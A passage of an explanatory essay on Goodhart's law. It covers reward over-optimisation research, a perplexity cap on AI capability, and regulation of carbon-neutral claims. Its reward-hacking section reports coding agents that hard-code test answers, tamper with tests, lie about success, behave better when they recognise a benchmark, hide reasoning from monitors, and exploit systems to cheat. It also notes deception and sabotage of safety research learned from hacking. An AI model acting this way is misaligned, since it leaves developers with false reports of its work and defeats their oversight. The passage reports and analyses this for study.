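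Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

More optimisation therefore helps only until K reaches about log M, after which the amount of data limits the gain. Adding data also helps slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well as its square root, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by selecting and reweighting ready-made answers,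 not by training a language model.

The gold score does not always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal reasoning experiment in which the model answered 42 of 84 test questions correctly at step 15, 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45, while its proxy reward went up. By the end of training its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points. A review, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), lists other possible shapes for the gold score's curve, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. It also describes an inaccurate proxy that does no harm, because it always overstates the goal by the same amount and so still ranks every option correctly. In the same way, a thermometer that reads two degrees high can still be used to find the warmest room.

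A proxy that agrees more often with the goal on a test set can give worse results when researchers optimise it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) show this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to imitate how a gold model, which stood in for the goal, judged pairs of stories, then used these judges to train story-writing models. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before their verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing models trained with verdict-only judges received higher ratings from the gold model.

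One pair of runs compared a reasoning judge before and after training, which raised its agreement with the gold model from 60% to 83%. The writer that learned from the trained judge reached a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the writer that learned from the untrained judge stood at 542. The trained judge still produced the higher peak, so accuracy did help for a while. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so they can't say that reasoning itself caused the difference, and a small follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive.

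### Why the goal turns down, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point with geometry. It describes a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Those frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy gets more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward therefore correspond to two directions with an angle between them.

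Suppose a walker is told to go north, but the real destination lies 60° east of north. On open ground, each metre walked brings the walker half a metre of progress towards the destination. If the walker then meets a wall and can get further north only by following it north-west, each metre still gains 0.71 metres to the north, so the proxy keeps improving, but it loses 0.26 metres of progress towards the destination. The angle between the instructions and the destination is the same in both cases, and the loss occurs because the wall constrains the walker's path.

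In the mathematical version, the walls are the faces of the solid. Optimisation tends to move in a straight line at first and then slide along one face after another, gaining less proxy reward per unit of distance each time. Turning along a new face may reduce the true reward, and is more likely to when the angle between proxy and goal is large.

This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true direction but is confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Scaling the proxy's direction to length 1, the rule is to stop as soon as

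gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ

For the walker, θ is 60°, so the threshold, sin θ, is 0.87. On open ground the ratio is 1 and the walker carries on, but at the wall it drops to 0.71 and the walker should stop. If the destination could be at most 30° from north, the threshold would be 0.5 and the walker should follow the wall, because each metre would bring some progress towards the destination even in the worst case.

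Neth worried that people might not stop in time because they often can't tell when true value begins to fall. This rule avoids that problem because it uses only the proxy and θ. But someone still has to estimate θ, perhaps by having experts judge a sample of cases, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too small. The distance moved is also difficult to measure outside small simulated worlds.

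Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in such worlds, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated environments. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule stops early enough to be safe for the worst direction within the angle, while for most of the other directions further optimisation would have increased the reward. The rule is therefore best suited to cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

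Developers of language models more often limit optimisation by penalising the model's KL divergence from its starting point. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also makes a more general argument for limiting optimisation. It gives conditions under which a very capable machine that maximises a fixed proxy does worse than one that acts at random. To avoid this, the proxy would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about the goal. With the right limit on optimisation, however, a proxy containing very little information can still do better than no optimisation,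 which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law. The first result assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences are more regular than that, which should make a safe proxy easier to specify.

### How rare, large errors change the result

A proxy can agree closely with the goal on average and still be useless for picking out the best options. Suppose a reward model scores a million answers whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. It scores every answer correctly except for 100 chosen at random, to which it mistakenly adds 1,000 points. Those 100 answers get the highest scores, although their true quality averages only about 50.

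| Answers kept, by highest score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 95 |
| 100 | 50 |

Being selective works very well up to a point, but the top 100 are all mistakes, so they are no better than a random sample.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies this effect in general. It assumes, as in regressional failure, that the measure equals the goal plus an independent error. What happens to the goal among the highest-scoring options then depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, errors many times the usual size almost never happen. In that case, as selection becomes stricter, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options shrinks towards zero, but very slowly, and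 the average value of the goal keeps rising.

If errors follow a power law, huge errors are rare but not negligible. When the goal has an upper limit, an extremely high score must come mostly from error. As selection becomes stricter, the selected options' average performance on the goal rises at first, then falls, and ends at the average for options picked at random. Before it reaches that level, the correlation between score and goal among the top options can turn negative, which makes further selection harmful.

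El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be with errors of this kind. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, the share selected should not be smaller than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

Even a correlation of 0.9 between the measure and the goal would justify selecting only about the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are too strict for some goals. If the goal has a heavy tail, as the error does, the harm starts only at much stricter selection. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the measure works very well for selecting the top scorers.

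The forest credits discussed earlier may have errors of the dangerous kind, since a few large issuers accounted for much of the excess.

Errors that depend on the goal can do much more damage than independent errors, which can only bring the goal back to its average. If the largest overstatements tend to occur where the goal is worst, strict selection favours the worst options, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines such dependence more closely. With normal distributions, it makes little difference, and the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing which options the measure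 overrates, as well as how heavy the tail is.

Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and being no more useful than before. It only has to produce a hugely overrated answer occasionally, which adds very little to the divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, loosening the penalty keeps improving the results. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. But they think the errors in real reward models probably depend on the goal, in which case the guarantee of improvement doesn't apply.

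## Reward hacking in current AI systems, and how far the comparison with organisations holds

Developers now train language models as coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision. They often reward the agent when its finished program passes automatic tests, which are a proxy for whether the software works. Reward hacking means scoring well on such a proxy without doing what the designers intended.

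Suppose a developer wants a function that adds up invoices and tests it on three examples. An agent could write code that adds up any invoice, or code that recognises the three examples and returns stored answers. Both versions pass, but only the first is useful. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that agents have also tampered with tests and looked up published solutions. The survey comes from MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. During training at OpenAI, one model wrote "Let's hack" at the end of its reasoning, after noting that the tests checked only what the program returned and proposing to report success without doing the work.

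A faulty reward can also distort behaviour in ways that don't look like cheating. OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality, and this model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The chatbot learned to mention them more often. OpenAI then used its answers to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins.

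### How often it happens

The rates below come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems; Cursor, which makes a coding tool; and *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026).

| Date | Model and test | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's o3, one task with five different prompts | 70–95% of attempts |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, early version of MirrorCode | about 80% of attempts |
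| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful solutions |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, tasks with tempting shortcuts | about 30% of attempts |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, same tasks | about 10% of attempts |

These figures don't show a trend, because the tests differ and some evaluators chose tasks that make hacking easy. Ordinary use looks less alarming, though the rate of misconduct is still high for a tool that people use every day. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research group, found flagrant or highly consequential misconduct, such as lying about success, in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined.

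Instructions made little difference in METR's 2025 test. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended.

The rate of reward hacking that evaluators find also depends on how they look for it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that METR's staff first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. They found far more attempts when they read every run on the affected tasks, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced suspicious scores. Other tests had a maximum score that honest runs could also reach, so no score looked suspicious. METR used another model to read the outputs from those tests, but it raised many false alarms.

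Reward hacking can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a task it can complete, measured by the time a human would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered none of these values reliable.

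Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. More capable models also generally hacked more on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models, but they hacked less on another benchmark, SpecBench.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But in one environment that peralice tested, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. If the result holds up, low cheating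 rates on tests that models can recognise may not carry over to ordinary work. Volkswagen deliberately built a similar flaw into its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them.

### What else models learn from hacking

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how learning to hack rewards affects the rest of a model's behaviour. According to Rogero, deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research became much more common. Further training on human preferences removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could therefore have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

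The most successful remedy in the study was "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. A model that hacks is then following instructions, so the training doesn't reward disobedience. Researchers don't understand well why this works, and later research found gaps in the protection. Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of hacking. This helps them detect it, but if they also use the monitor's results as part of the reward, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and continue hacking.

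Fixing one loophole at a time has not worked well either. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, and OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI closed the loopholes and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to use the system. Soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

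### A limit based on perplexity

AI developers also have to choose proxies for their own goals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. No instrument measures this relative capability directly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as a shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

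Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

If a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a text, its log-perplexity in base 2 would be (1 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2, and its perplexity would be 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers take this measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. They also call log-perplexity "loss".

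Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the technical case eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, that OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8, and that each drop brought new abilities. Under the proposed limit, developers would agree not to take loss below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models better.

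A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also accounts for improvements in how efficiently developers use that power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point and Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, who considers perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. But Mowshowitz estimates that perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress in that period came from later stages of training.

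Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a pretrained model to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

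| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. According to the summary in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

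Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a cap would leave untouched. Using 19 models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted the equation

capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Here c is the yearly improvement among models that predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points, which is 52% (margin of error 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because companies would move staff and computers to whatever the cap didn't cover. Ivanov points out that halving the speed could still be worthwhile.

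A company close to this limit could also make its model's loss look worse than it is. It would want a high perplexity, whereas universities want a low emissions figure. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, however capable it is. An inspector would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones.

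Even honest companies can get different numbers for equally good predictions. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 100 words equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, the loss per token is 2 for the first and 1.5 for the second. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of words or characters would fix this, as OpenAI staff quickly replied. David Manheim, who also helped to classify the four ways a proxy fails, thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

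OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures are mainly evidence against using loss alone. Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. All of these would be harder to game at once, though reward hacking can distort a capability score too. Kaplan also wants outside auditors working inside the companies, whereas Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance. This may matter more than the choice of measure, because a company that reported its own results unchecked could easily manipulate any of these measures.

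### Where the comparison holds

Coding agents, AI companies and carbon-neutral universities all work with measures that leave something out, and they shift their effort to whatever still improves the number. When developers block agents' access to published answers on one website, the agents often find copies on another. A university that can no longer use old certificates may buy credits instead. An AI company that reaches a perplexity limit can do more reinforcement learning. On one benchmark that Rogero cites, this kind of training is associated with more reward hacking, so the limit could encourage training that makes models harder to trust.

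Optimisation pressure is much stronger in machine learning, where a training run can score an enormous number of attempts and reinforce whatever worked, than at a university that buys credits a few times a year. The over-optimisation curves therefore can't predict how quickly a carbon target will start to do harm. The market for carbon credits is a closer parallel, because many developers try different projects and baselines, and buyers often choose the cheapest credits. Buyers can end up with the credits whose climate benefits are most exaggerated, even if none of them is looking for a loophole.

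### Where the comparison breaks down

Staff can know what a target is for and care about that purpose, even if surrogation sometimes makes them lose sight of it. The evidence suggests that AI systems can also state what their designers wanted, but that this does not reliably control what they do. In one benchmark, 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, and some models have hacked after referring to the instruction not to. Employees under pressure can behave in the same way, as they did at Wells Fargo, but they can also refuse, resign or speak to a journalist. Some people will give up a position for the goal behind a measure, as Tim Searchinger did when he resigned over forest carbon accounting.

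Outsiders also scrutinise organisations, and they don't have to rely on the official number. Journalists investigated rainforest credits, and a student newspaper questioned Duke's neutrality. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives an example from English hospitals, which had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% said they had been. Some hospitals had made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Evaluators such as METR play a similar role for AI, but they mostly test finished models. During training, it is up to the developer to notice that the reward is wrong.

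This kind of check works best when the people a measure is meant to serve can quickly tell whether it is working. Patients know how long they waited, but measurements of the atmosphere can't show whether a university's credits were real, and a protected forest may burn decades after the university has made its claim. In the over-optimisation experiments, researchers saw the decline as it happened and could have gone back to a saved version of the model, whereas a university can't take back the carbon dioxide it has emitted.

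In carbon accounting, the companies being measured also help write the rules. Companies were among the strongest opponents of hourly matching in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's consultation, and OpenAI and Anthropic are now debating a measure that would limit them both. A coding agent has no say in its developer's choice of tests, and if it alters them, everyone can agree that something has gone wrong. But if companies persuade a standards body to adopt a lenient method, the misleading figure complies with the rules and an auditor will approve it. Gaming by organisations can therefore be harder to identify than gaming by software, even though it happens more slowly and in public.

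### Do remedies for overfitting work for institutions?

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that institutions borrow remedies for overfitting. A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples and keeps improving on those examples while getting worse on new ones. Sohl-Dickstein sees the same pattern in many institutions, such as schools that teach to the test.

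The analogy with overfitting has a weakness that matters for carbon targets. Overfitting happens largely because a model is trained on a limited sample of the cases it will face, so more examples usually help. But if a university's net emissions figure excludes Scope 3, calculating it more often will not fix the omission. Remedies that stop people from exploiting accidental features of a measure may do nothing about what the measure excludes by design.

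Sohl-Dickstein considers **early stopping** the most effective remedy in machine learning. Developers keep some examples out of training and stop training when performance on them gets worse. A university could track the gas it burns, without rewarding anyone for the figure, and reconsider its target if net emissions fell while gas use rose. Duke's decision to replace its neutrality target is a rough example, but it is too early to tell whether that will lower emissions. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests halting stock trading when prices swing too far. China introduced such a rule in January 2016, and trading stopped for the day on two of the first four trading days. Regulators then suspended the rule, and many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the halt. People can anticipate a stopping rule and change their behaviour, so the remedy is less reliable for them than for a model.

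**Added noise** has better evidence, at least in the form of random inspection. In machine learning, small random changes during training make it harder for a model to fit accidental details. For schools, Sohl-Dickstein suggests holding tests on unannounced dates, so that pupils cram less. Brazil's federal government has used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit, and the economists Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimated in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. The lottery makes audited and unaudited municipalities comparable, so the study can estimate the effect of being audited. It doesn't show whether unpredictable audits work better than announced ones.

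**Penalties on extremes** have the weakest support. In machine learning, they discourage a model from relying too heavily on any one feature. For organisations, Sohl-Dickstein suggests, for example, a court fee that rises with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation brings, so that ten lawsuits would cost 100 times as much as one. He offers this as an idea to consider and gives no evidence that it would work. A penalty on every unusual result would also punish a university that had cut its gas use unusually fast. Penalising only heavy reliance on credits would make more sense, but somebody would first have to identify credits as the problem.

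Sohl-Dickstein also notes that making a model much larger often reduces overfitting, but calls it a terrible idea to make institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals. The exception is sensible, and it shows that a remedy's success in machine learning is not enough reason to recommend it for institutions.

Using several measures has more direct experimental support, though it isn't one of the remedies for overfitting. Thomas and Uminsky recommend it because several measures are harder to game at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, but they don't report whether its lawyers' work improved. The surrogation experiments by Choi and colleagues, whose results also supported using several measures rather than one, are better evidence.

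## Rules on carbon-neutral claims

Consumer law can change what a company gains from its net emissions figure, whereas most remedies for a failing proxy change how an organisation measures or checks itself. A company that buys credits to reach zero usually wants to tell its customers, so it has less reason to buy them if it can't advertise "carbon neutral". The figure still has the same flaws, but fewer people gain by improving it.

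The European Union has gone furthest in regulating carbon-neutral claims. Member states had to write the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), known as the Empowering Consumers directive, into their own laws by March 2026, and it has applied since 27 September 2026. It amends the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices, so it covers only what businesses tell consumers.

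### What the EU prohibits and allows

That law contains a blacklist of practices that are always illegal. For any other practice, an authority has to show that it would probably change an average consumer's decision. The directive adds offset-based claims about products to the blacklist. The table shows how the new rules apply to some typical claims, using examples from the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), the Luxembourg government and CSR Tools' *The EmpCo Directive and the New EU FAQ* (2026).

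| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| "This flight is climate neutral", because the airline pays for reforestation | Blacklisted |
| "Climate neutral", with no explanation in the advertisement | Blacklisted, unless the product meets a recognised environmental standard relevant to the claim |
| "Our product is 100% CO2 neutral", when only one manufacturing stage has stopped using fossil fuels | Blacklisted |
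| "Climate neutral by 2030" | Misleading without a detailed, funded and independently checked plan |
| "We are a carbon-neutral company", with the use of credits explained | Judged case by case |
| "Reduced CO2 impact", with the changes in production explained | Allowed if true |
| "We finance a reforestation project in Kenya" | Allowed if not misleading |

The directive bans offset-based product claims for two reasons. Consumers may think that the claim describes the product or how it is made, or that using the product has no effect on the environment. The directive also states that a product's actual impact and offsets bought elsewhere "are not equivalent". The quality of the credits therefore makes no difference. An airline can't use offsets to call a flight neutral, even if every credit represents a real tonne or the advertisement fully explains the offsetting.

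The ban covers services as well as goods, but not claims about a whole company. An airline that only flies passengers could therefore try to call itself carbon neutral, though it couldn't say so of any of its flights. This distinction makes little sense for the climate, but it is easier to defend as consumer protection because shoppers mostly compare products. The company would still have to explain the claim in the same advertisement, and a court could still find it misleading. A European company that was neutral only for the emissions it directly controls, as the University at Buffalo is, would also have to state that limit in the claim, because the blacklist includes claims about an entire business that are true of only part of it.

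Sustainability reports usually fall outside the rules because companies write them for investors, but the rules do cover a figure copied from a report into an advertisement. Companies can't always avoid the rules by addressing investors. *The European Commission's New Green Claims Guidance* (Inside Energy & Environment, 2025) describes a Spanish case in which the oil company Repsol argued that it had published its statements on a website for investors. The court, applying the older law, said that such statements could still influence consumers by improving the company's image, and that it had to assess each one separately.

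The rules may also push companies towards other flattering numbers. The blacklist deals with offsetting but doesn't mention electricity certificates. The directive's example of an acceptably specific claim is that all the energy used to make some packaging came from renewable sources. A company might try to support that claim with unbundled certificates, and an authority that objected would have to show that the claim misled people. The European Commission also accepts that some plant-based products may store more carbon than their production emits, if a life cycle assessment proves it, which could bring the dispute over forest accounting into advertising.

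### Enforcement and the German cases

Each country enforces the rules through its existing consumer law. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, for example, names the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission as the responsible body. The European Commission expects authorities to deal with the most serious cases first and to consider whether a company has made reasonable efforts to comply. The European Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the directive means.

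The directive has no transition period, even for packaging printed before the deadline, though companies can cover a banned claim with a sticker. Germany has added a rule, in force until September 2028, that requires courts to treat goods already on the market proportionately. According to CSR Tools, which sells compliance checks, the rule doesn't cover websites, advertising or services.

In Germany, competitors and consumer associations can also take companies to court, and did so before the directive applied. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against the sweet maker Katjes, which had advertised that it made all its products in a climate-neutral way. Katjes had supported climate projects, but its production still caused emissions. The court held that readers could take "climate neutral" to mean either reductions or offsets, so the advertisement itself had to explain which was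 meant.

In August 2025 a Frankfurt court stopped Apple from advertising a watch as CO2-neutral. Apple relied partly on eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay, but the leases on three-quarters of the land were due to end in 2029, and the court thought consumers would expect the carbon to stay stored until about 2050. The judges had to examine the leases to decide this. Under the new ban, a court only has to establish that the claim rests on offsetting, which is much easier than deciding whether the claimed carbon savings are real.

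In the most recent ruling, announced on 4 December 2026, the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, which had also sued Apple, won a case against Vodafone's German company at the Düsseldorf Regional Court. Vodafone had advertised that it was aiming for "net zero emissions" in its value chain by 2040. According to Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the company may no longer do so without adequately explaining what that means and how it will get there. The ruling, as the group describes it, matches the directive's rule on future claims, which requires a realistic public plan with measurable, dated targets, resources set aside to meet them, and regular progress checks by an independent expert.

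The rule makes it harder to use a distant pledge to delay cuts, but its effect depends largely on the expert. Companies choose their own expert, who can come from a private consultancy, and the directive doesn't prescribe a method. An expert who depends on the company for future work has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor of carbon credits does.

Deutsche Umwelthilfe has also demanded that Swiss International Air Lines stop advertising "CO2-neutral" flying, a claim based on offset projects and alternative fuels. No court has ruled on the demand. The group says it will enforce the rules itself as long as the authorities do too little, so enforcement in Germany may depend heavily on which companies such groups pursue.

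### Britain, Australia and the United States

In November 2026 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates advertising in Britain, ruled against four companies that had promised "carbon neutral" or "carbon positive" delivery. Sillitoe (2026) reports in *ASA ruling* that all four had paid for offsets but none of the advertisements said so. The authority accepted that the claims covered only delivery, but held that consumers needed to know whether neutrality came from emissions cuts, carbon credits or both. It also rejected the argument that the advertisements had no room to explain this, because even a search advertisement has 270 characters.

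On 20 October 2026, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission published a guide explaining how it will apply the existing ban on misleading conduct to emissions claims. *ACCC says ads can't present bought carbon credits as emission cuts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator will ask what an ordinary person would take an advertisement to mean. A company that says it has halved its emissions when it has instead bought credits would probably mislead people, even if its accounts were correct. Credits from projects that only avoided emissions can't support a claim of "zero impact".

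In the United States, the main test is a lawsuit against Delta Air Lines, which announced in February 2020 that it would become the first carbon-neutral airline. Mayanna Berrin, a passenger, sued in May 2023 on behalf of Californians who had flown with Delta since March 2020 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Delta argued that federal airline law blocked her claims, but the court disagreed in March 2024 (Climate Litigation Database, *Berrin v. Delta Air Lines Inc*.).

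On 28 July 2026 the court let Berrin's claim for damages proceed. It found a genuine dispute over whether she had relied on Delta's statements and lost money by buying flights in 2021 and 2022. But it dismissed her request for an order against future carbon-neutral claims, partly because she had no current plans to fly with Delta and partly because Delta had switched its advertising to "net zero by 2050". As of September 2026, the Climate Litigation Database listed no decision on whether Berrin could represent other passengers, and the court had not decided whether Delta's statements were false.

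Changing its slogan helped Delta in California because Berrin's complaint did not cover the new one. In the EU, the new slogan would need a detailed plan and an independent expert. The next table compares how each system would treat "carbon neutral delivery" if the seller relied on credits and clearly said so.

| Place | Basis | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Directive in force | Banned |
| Britain | Advertising code, as applied in rulings | Allowed with good evidence |
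| Australia | Guidance on existing law | Depends on what consumers would understand |
| California | Existing law, in a pending lawsuit | Undecided |

Disclosure rules like Britain's leave most of the reward for claiming carbon neutrality in place, since many customers may see "carbon neutral" and skip the explanation. The EU's ban removes that reward for product claims, but it also stops a company from making an honest, fully explained claim based on good credits.

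### Whether buyers of good credits need protection

IETA, a trade body for carbon markets, objects that legal risk deters companies from buying credits. Holder (2026), in *IETA*, reports that the group wants governments to create a "safe harbour" for buyers of high-quality credits, with conditions that would protect them from greenwashing lawsuits. This proposal is not in force.

The worry that lawsuits will deter companies from buying carbon credits is reasonable. Suppose a company buys 100,000 credits at $4 each, for $400,000. If advertising them brings a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $20 million, the expected legal cost is $1 million. That brings the expected total to $1.4 million, three and a half times the price of the credits. A careful buyer faces much the same risk as a careless one if courts can't easily tell good credits from bad.

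The risk comes mainly from the claim, however, and a company can buy credits without calling anything neutral. It is doubtful that many would. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University says that companies have not been able to use credits in the EU's emissions trading system since 2021, so European demand is mainly voluntary and comes largely from corporate climate claims. If those claims lose their value, companies will probably buy fewer credits, including good ones.

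Campaigners doubt that anyone can reliably certify which credits deserve protection. SOMO's *The carbon offset industry on trial* (2026) points out that developers typically pay the auditors and certifiers. Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) reports that more than 130 groups want the United Nations to suspend the first credits approved under its new "high-integrity" market, which came from a cookstove project in Myanmar. Lang's *UN special rapporteur warns that carbon markets fail* (2026) reports that Elisa Morgera, the UN special rapporteur on climate change and human rights, has called for "an urgent reassessment" of carbon markets as a whole.

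A safe harbour based on a quality label would also turn the label into a target. Sellers would have more reason to obtain it by any means the rules allowed, and buyers would have less reason to check the credits themselves. A narrower version seems safer. It would protect a company that accurately states how many credits it bought, from which project and at what cost, but not one that claims neutrality. The EU already allows such statements if they don't mislead. The Australian regulator's approach is another partial answer. When deciding how to enforce the law, the regulator considers whether a company made genuine efforts to check its information.

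### Cutting, falling silent or changing the wording

Whether a ban helps the climate depends on what companies do instead. Suppose a product causes 10,000 tonnes of emissions a year, and the company that makes it covers them with 10,000 credits at $4 each, of which only 16% represent real emission cuts. For about the same money, the company could cut 3,000 tonnes of its own emissions.

| What the company does | Own cuts | Real tonnes from credits | Total |
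|---|---|---|---|
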